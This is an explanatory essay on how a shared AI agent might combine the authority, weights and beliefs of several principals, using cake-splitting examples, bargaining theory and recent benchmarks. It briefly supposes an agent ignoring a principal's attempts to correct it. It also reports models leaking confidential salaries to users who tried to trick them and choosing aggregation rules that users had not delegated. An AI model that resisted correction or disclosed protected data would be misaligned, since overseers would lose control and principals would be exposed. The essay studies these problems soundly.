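*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, distinguishes two ways of combining principals' authority. Under *all-of* authority, the agent acts only if every relevant principal has authorised the action, so each has a veto. Under *any-of* authority, one principal's approval is enough. The default is all-of, because an agent that quietly accepts one approval will act without the full authority it needs.

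With any-of authority, Alice and Bob could each order the robot to hand over the whole cake, and the result would depend on who spoke first. With all-of authority, the robot does nothing until both agree. Agreement becomes harder to reach as the group grows. If ten principals each independently approve 95% of proposals, all ten approve only about 60%.

Any-of authority seems safer for an emergency stop, since one principal who sees the agent misbehaving should be able to halt it, but it also lets Bob halt the agent because he is losing. Suppose the cake is red and the robot is carrying it to Alice. Bob stops the robot and offers to restart it if it halves the cake. He was about to get nothing, so he loses nothing by stopping it. Neither can now get any cake without the other's consent, so both fallbacks are 0, and both bargaining solutions halve the cake.

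Alice and Bob can foresee this when they sign. The colour policy is then worth 20 to each instead of 27, so the button cancels the whole gain from shifting weights. They lose nothing from the button if the robot was going to halve the cake anyway.

The principals could limit the damage by letting anyone pause the agent but no one renegotiate the terms. When paused, the robot would put the cake in the fridge, and after restarting it would finish carrying the cake to Alice. This works as long as delay does little harm. If the cake will spoil by evening, Bob can still bargain by threatening a long pause.

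### Quitting and renegotiating

Bob may also gain by leaving altogether. Suppose the losing principal can quit after seeing the colour and get a fixed amount elsewhere, so the robot must offer at least that much to keep them. Suppose too that the robot can cut slices of any size, and that each principal's utility rises evenly from 0 to 20 over the first half of the cake and from 20 to 30 over the second.

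| What the loser could get by quitting | Slice needed to keep them | Each principal's expected utility at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 27 |
| 5 | One eighth | 25.25 |
| 10 | One quarter | 23.5 |
| 15 | Three eighths | 21.75 |
| 20 | Half | 20 |

Each unit a loser could get by quitting lowers the contract's value to both principals by 0.35. A deposit can replace the slice. If quitting is worth 10, a deposit of more than 10, forfeited by anyone who quits, restores the value to 27. Two firms could leave the deposit with a bank, but two states may not trust anyone to hold it.

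Bob needs some such threat because Alice has no reason to renegotiate otherwise. Critch's theorem implies that, while both weights are positive and the principals update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the rest of an efficient policy remains efficient at every later date, so there is no new deal that both would prefer. Desai and colleagues' grid-world estimates show how far the losing principal's prospects can fall in the meantime.

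Frozen weights create the opposite problem. Before each new cake, Alice and Bob would both prefer the colour policy to halving. If the robot refuses to switch, they can agree that whoever guesses the colour wrong will hand over their half. So the principals can still bet when the agent's weights are frozen, but they have to settle the bet themselves. That may be safer for the agent, but the loser still gets no cake.

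### Keeping later options open

An agent can also make renegotiation pointless by ruling out what one principal wanted. If a machine can learn to make either tea or coffee, and the tea drinker has slightly more weight, the machine may specialise in tea for good. It then couldn't make coffee even if the principals later agreed to give the coffee drinker more weight.

A proposal from 2021 would penalise the agent for losing its ability to serve any of its principals. It extends a single-principal method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. In a simulated game, that method kept an agent from destroying fragile patterns that nobody had told it to protect. Under the 2021 proposal, the agent would stay able to pursue different goals until its principals gave it a new objective.

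This caution can mean giving up value early on. Suppose a security system can specialise in guarding the route its owners now consider more dangerous. A specialised system is worth 10 a year while they still want that route guarded and nothing afterwards. A flexible system is worth 6 a year. If the owners change their minds after one year with probability $c$, specialising at once has an expected value of $10+10(1-c)$ over two years. Staying flexible for a year and then specialising is worth 16. Waiting is better only if $c$ is above 40%.

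The proposal is only a sketch. The penalty would not prevent an agent that could still make Bob's coffee from ignoring his attempts to correct it. It would also interfere with shifting weights, because giving the winner an entire cake is irreversible, and the penalty discourages such steps.

### Influence over what the agent observes

Shifting weights give a principal a reason to tamper with the evidence. If Bob can paint a red cake green before the robot sees it, he gets the whole cake. When he signs, he thinks there is a 10% chance he will need the paint, so it adds only 3 to his expected utility. Once he has seen a red cake, the paint is worth 30 to him, so he may cheat even if he signed in good faith.

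Alice should value the colour policy at $27(1-t)$ if she thinks there is a probability $t$ that Bob would repaint a red cake and get away with it. She prefers halving once $t$ is above 26%.

In a long-running system, the effects of small interventions compound. Take the two principals who expect a sensor to raise an alarm on 60% and 50% of days. Each time the first principal turns a quiet day into an alarm day, that principal's relative weight becomes 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. Ten false alarms in a year multiply it by about 58.

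This matters even if nobody cheats. A firm that plans to test its own equipment next week can predict the resulting alarms better than its partner can. Critch's formula accounts for the agent's actions but not the principals' actions, so it gives the firm the same credit for causing an event as for foreseeing it. The incentive to tamper is an inference from applying the formula where principals can affect the observations it rewards them for predicting, and Critch's theorem does not establish it.

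Under frozen weights or an imposed prior, Bob gains nothing by painting the cake, because the robot splits it in half whatever its colour. Evidence still affects the robot's choices when the principals share a goal, as with the reform, but anyone who fakes evidence for the reform suffers along with everyone else if it fails.

Better records would help. *MPAC* requires that every principal be able to check afterwards what happened, who decided it and on what information. But knowing what happened may not be enough. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people can sometimes observe an action without being able to prove it to a court or regulator. Alice might see the paint on Bob's sleeve but not have enough proof for a legal case. The principals would do better to base the weights on observations that none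 of them can easily alter.

### Who gains power under the other rules

Frozen weights let every principal know its share years ahead, which may be their main attraction for a cautious state. They also preserve the influence of a principal whose forecasts keep being wrong. In the two firms' security system, suppose the firm that expects attacks through the server has 51% of the weight and neither firm revises its forecast. The system then always guards the server, and if 90% of attacks come by email, it stops only one attack in ten. The other firm can see the mistake but cannot correct it unless the contract provides for a review.

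Under an imposed common prior, whoever sets or revises the prior has control, though how much depends on the decision. In the cake example, the probability of red makes no difference, but in the shared reform example, raising the probability of state A from 67.5% to 70.5% reverses the decision. If the probability comes from an AI model, an ordinary software update could cause such a change without either principal voting on it. Fixing the model version in the contract prevents that, but the principals must then rely on an ageing model.

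Under bargaining, a party's influence depends on its fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. Fallbacks matter when the parties sign and again whenever someone can force new talks, and by then the agent itself may have changed them. Suppose Bob hosts the robot and would keep it if the partnership ended. His fallback becomes 30, because the robot would bring him every cake, while Alice's stays at 0. Any new bargain must then give him everything, so physical custody could matter more than any weight in the contract.

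Dominance rules favour whoever defines the default. After launch, the default will often be whatever the agent is already doing, so a principal who likes the current policy can preserve it just by leaving the alternatives unranked. If the default is instead to shut down, the principal who needs the agent least has the advantage.

| Rule | Point about control | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting weights | A poor predictor's weight can fall to almost nothing | Follows from Critch's theorem |
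| Shifting weights | The loser gains by quitting or forcing new talks | Inferred; the theorem assumes no control after launch |
| Shifting weights | Principals gain by influencing observations | Inferred; the model leaves principals out of the environment |
| Frozen weights | Shares are foreseeable, and poor predictors keep theirs | True by definition |
| Imposed common prior | A small revision can reverse a decision | Arithmetic for the reform; who would exploit it is inferred |
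| Bargaining | A better fallback can bring a better bargain | Follows from the formulas; repeated renegotiation is inferred |
| Dominance rules | Some pairs of policies stay unranked | Follows from the definitions; the power of whoever sets the default is inferred |

### Consent before launch and acceptance afterwards

One argument for holding Bob to the colour policy is that he knew the terms and preferred them. People who buy fire insurance can't reclaim their premiums just because the house didn't burn down, and insurance would collapse if they could. Also, each principal expected to gain from the contract only because they thought the other would honour it.

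The comparison with insurance has a limit. A householder whose house didn't burn down can still think the policy was worth buying. Suppose Alice and Bob make a separate bet of this kind on each of a long series of cakes, with equal weights every time. Each cake gives them a total of 30, so at least one of them must average 15 or less, whatever colours turn up. Halving every cake would have given that person 20 each time. Both can consent in advance, but they can't both end up better off than under halving.

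The person who consented to a shared agent may be gone when the losses come. A government might sign the contract and leave office before its weight in the agent's decisions collapses, and its successor would inherit losses from a forecast the successor never made. Advance consent seems to me strongest for short contracts with small stakes, between principals who can absorb a loss.

### Simulated bargaining

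Some philosophers and AI researchers want agents to work out for themselves what people would agree to. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from contractualism, the view that people with different values can find out what to do by asking what they would agree to under fair conditions. Under these conditions, each party must join freely, expect to do better than with its best outside option, and face no deception, manipulation or coercion. Levine and colleagues argue that this keeps any party from imposing its views on the rest.

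Bringing everyone affected together is usually impractical, so they propose cheaper approximations. In a new situation with many parties, people might need to bargain in person. In other cases, the agent could model the parties and simulate their negotiation, and for routine matters it could apply a rule that an earlier negotiation had produced. The agent picks the method $m$ that maximises

$$E\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\Big]$$

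where $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is person $i$'s gain over having no agreement, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. The first term is the Nash product.

In the example of the robot that can bake Bob a tart, halving the cake gives a product of 400. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Bob values the tart at 15 and a 60% chance that he values it at 5. Simulating the negotiation would reveal which value is right, and the robot would bake the tart only if it is 15, for a product of 450. The expected product is then 420, so the simulation is worthwhile if running it takes less than 20 off that figure.

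The formula is flawed because, unlike the Nash solution, it depends on the units of utility. If Bob multiplied his utilities by ten, the Nash solution would stay the same, but the simulation would be worth up to 200. The units therefore affect how hard the agent tries to find a fair bargain, so the principals would have to agree on them after all.

Differences in belief cause a larger problem. Levine and colleagues give the parties in their ideal negotiation perfect information. If Alice and Bob knew the colour, or merely shared a probability for it, the Nash solution with fallbacks of 0 would halve the cake. An agent that simulated this ideal would therefore turn down the bet that both real principals want, while one that simulated them with their actual beliefs would accept it. Appealing to a hypothetical agreement leaves open the central question of whose beliefs the agent should use.

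Critics can also question a simulation's authority. LaCroix argues that AI alignment is a matter of governance, in which institutions must decide whose interests count and give affected communities ways to contest decisions. The argument is about alignment in general, but it also applies to simulated bargaining, because a simulated Bob cannot complain that the agent has misunderstood him. Levine and colleagues allow for going back to the people concerned, so the dispute is partly about how often to do so. A simulation seems useful for drafting terms but weak as evidence that anyone has accepted them.

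A recent experiment shows how a simulated party can lose the freedom to refuse. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model, Qwen3-14B, by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated 1,100 dilemmas, such as who should get a hospital's last ventilator, and the two copies took opposing personas from a set of 25 pairs. After each of up to seven rounds, another model judged whether the copies had agreed. The same model then scored their final answer from 0 to 5 on how well it expanded people's capacity to act. The copies earned 0 if they failed to agree.

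The trained model resolved conflicts substantially better than a version trained without negotiation. But because training never rewarded walking away, the model learned to reach agreements, including ones that a real party with a good fallback would reject.

### Models that serve several users

Current models have trouble even with clear rules about who may do what. Besides the test in which a chief executive outranks an engineer, Yang and colleagues ran two other tests. In the first, the model had to protect confidential information, such as salaries, from unauthorised users who tried to trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting the information but only 60.4 for helping the people entitled to it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

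Such leaks matter for a shared agent that holds its principals' private forecasts and fallbacks. If the agent reveals Alice's fallback to Bob over a long conversation, he can use it in their next negotiation.

In the other test, the model had to arrange a meeting between people with different free times. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the highest success rate, at 80.1%. It succeeded 85.2% of the time when participants disclosed their full availability at the start and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. Larger groups made the task harder. Unlike principals in a bargain, the participants had no reason to hide anything.

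The users and organisations were synthetic, but human raters found a sample of the access and meeting cases plausible. Yang and colleagues warn against treating a fixed hierarchy as a recommendation and want users to be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

### Who chooses the rule

When users haven't said how to combine their preferences, a model that gives a single answer has in effect chosen a rule for them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested how often this happens, using cases in which two users rated the same five options. In one case, the first user's ratings were 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second user's were 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The third option has the highest total, 10, so a rule that adds up the ratings would pick it. But the first user rates that option only 1, so a rule that protects the less satisfied user would pick the fourth, which totals 8 and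 gets a 4 from both users.

Du used 1,000 sets of invented ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings. In 600 of each, the two rules favoured different options. Du gave every set to three models under three conditions, which produced 18,000 responses. In the three conditions, the users either didn't mention how to combine the ratings, kept that decision for themselves, or left it to the model. The table covers the cases where the rules conflict.

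| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option when users said nothing | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Did so when users kept the decision | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Did so when users delegated it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chose the highest total when delegated, invented ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Chose the highest total when delegated, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

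The models nearly always chose for users who hadn't said how to handle the trade-off. They almost never did so when users told them not to decide the trade-off themselves and to consult the users first if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. Instead, the models explained which option each approach would favour and asked which approach the users wanted. When both users had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases, so the instruction didn't simply make them refuse to answer.

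People who let a model choose the aggregation rule may not know which rule they are agreeing to. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use, but they differed in which one they chose when left to decide. Even when Du repeated an identical prompt that left the rule open, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 20.4% of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 10.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.0%.

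Du's tests involved single exchanges between a model and two users, with numerical ratings and no disagreement about facts. The choice of rule would probably be harder to notice in a shared agent that also combines beliefs, since its principals would have to ask how it averages their beliefs as well as their preferences. The principals should name the rule in the contract and say who may change it.

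No publicly documented product seems to use bargained or shifting weights. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a September 2026 review, describes existing controls that link each user to a role, a set of permissions and a record of actions. It lists resolving conflicts among several principals as a future direction, and suggests social choice theory and mechanism design as possible sources of methods. The review may have missed private systems that already use such weights.

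Designs for multi-user agents tend to use fixed ranks. *Harness-MU* (2026) gives each user an unchangeable profile with a level of authority in a strictly ordered hierarchy. If Alice outranked Bob in such a system and higher rank always prevailed, she would get every cake, no matter how badly she predicted its colour.

### Institutions with fixed or adjusted votes

States have shared control of valuable systems before, sometimes with fixed votes. Five countries' seats on the United Nations Security Council have carried a veto since 1945, although the balance of power has changed a great deal. Like frozen weights, these vetoes are predictable but hard to correct.

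Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, adjusted each member's voting weight to match its investment share, which depended on how much it used the satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research organisation Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Forethought considers Intelsat a closer match than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

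Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* later set out a more detailed proposal. Its main aims are to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. It also avoids locking in major decisions where possible. A small group of democracies would found the project. Votes would be tied to equity, and the United States would hold 52% of them.

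A share of votes works differently from a weight in an agent's objective. If Alice had 52% of the weight, the robot would still halve the cake. If she had 52% of the votes and a simple majority decided, she could take every cake. Under a two-thirds majority, she could block any decision but couldn't make one alone. A treaty that copies the percentages without setting a voting threshold doesn't settle how power is divided.

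Intelsat isn't a precedent for Critch's shifting weights either, because its members gained votes by using the satellites, not by making good forecasts. Usage was also a reasonable measure of a member's stake in a telephone network, but a country can have a lot at stake in an AGI project without using its products, for example if they eliminate its workers' jobs or strengthen a hostile neighbour. With usage-based votes, the heaviest users might also grow richer, use more and gain still more votes.

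A state that left Intelsat couldn't take the satellites with it, but a state that left an AGI project might keep trained staff, technical secrets or a copy of the model. A commenter on a forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might rule the idea out. If so, each member's fallback would improve as the project succeeded, and the members with the best access could demand new terms just when the shared agent had become most valuable.
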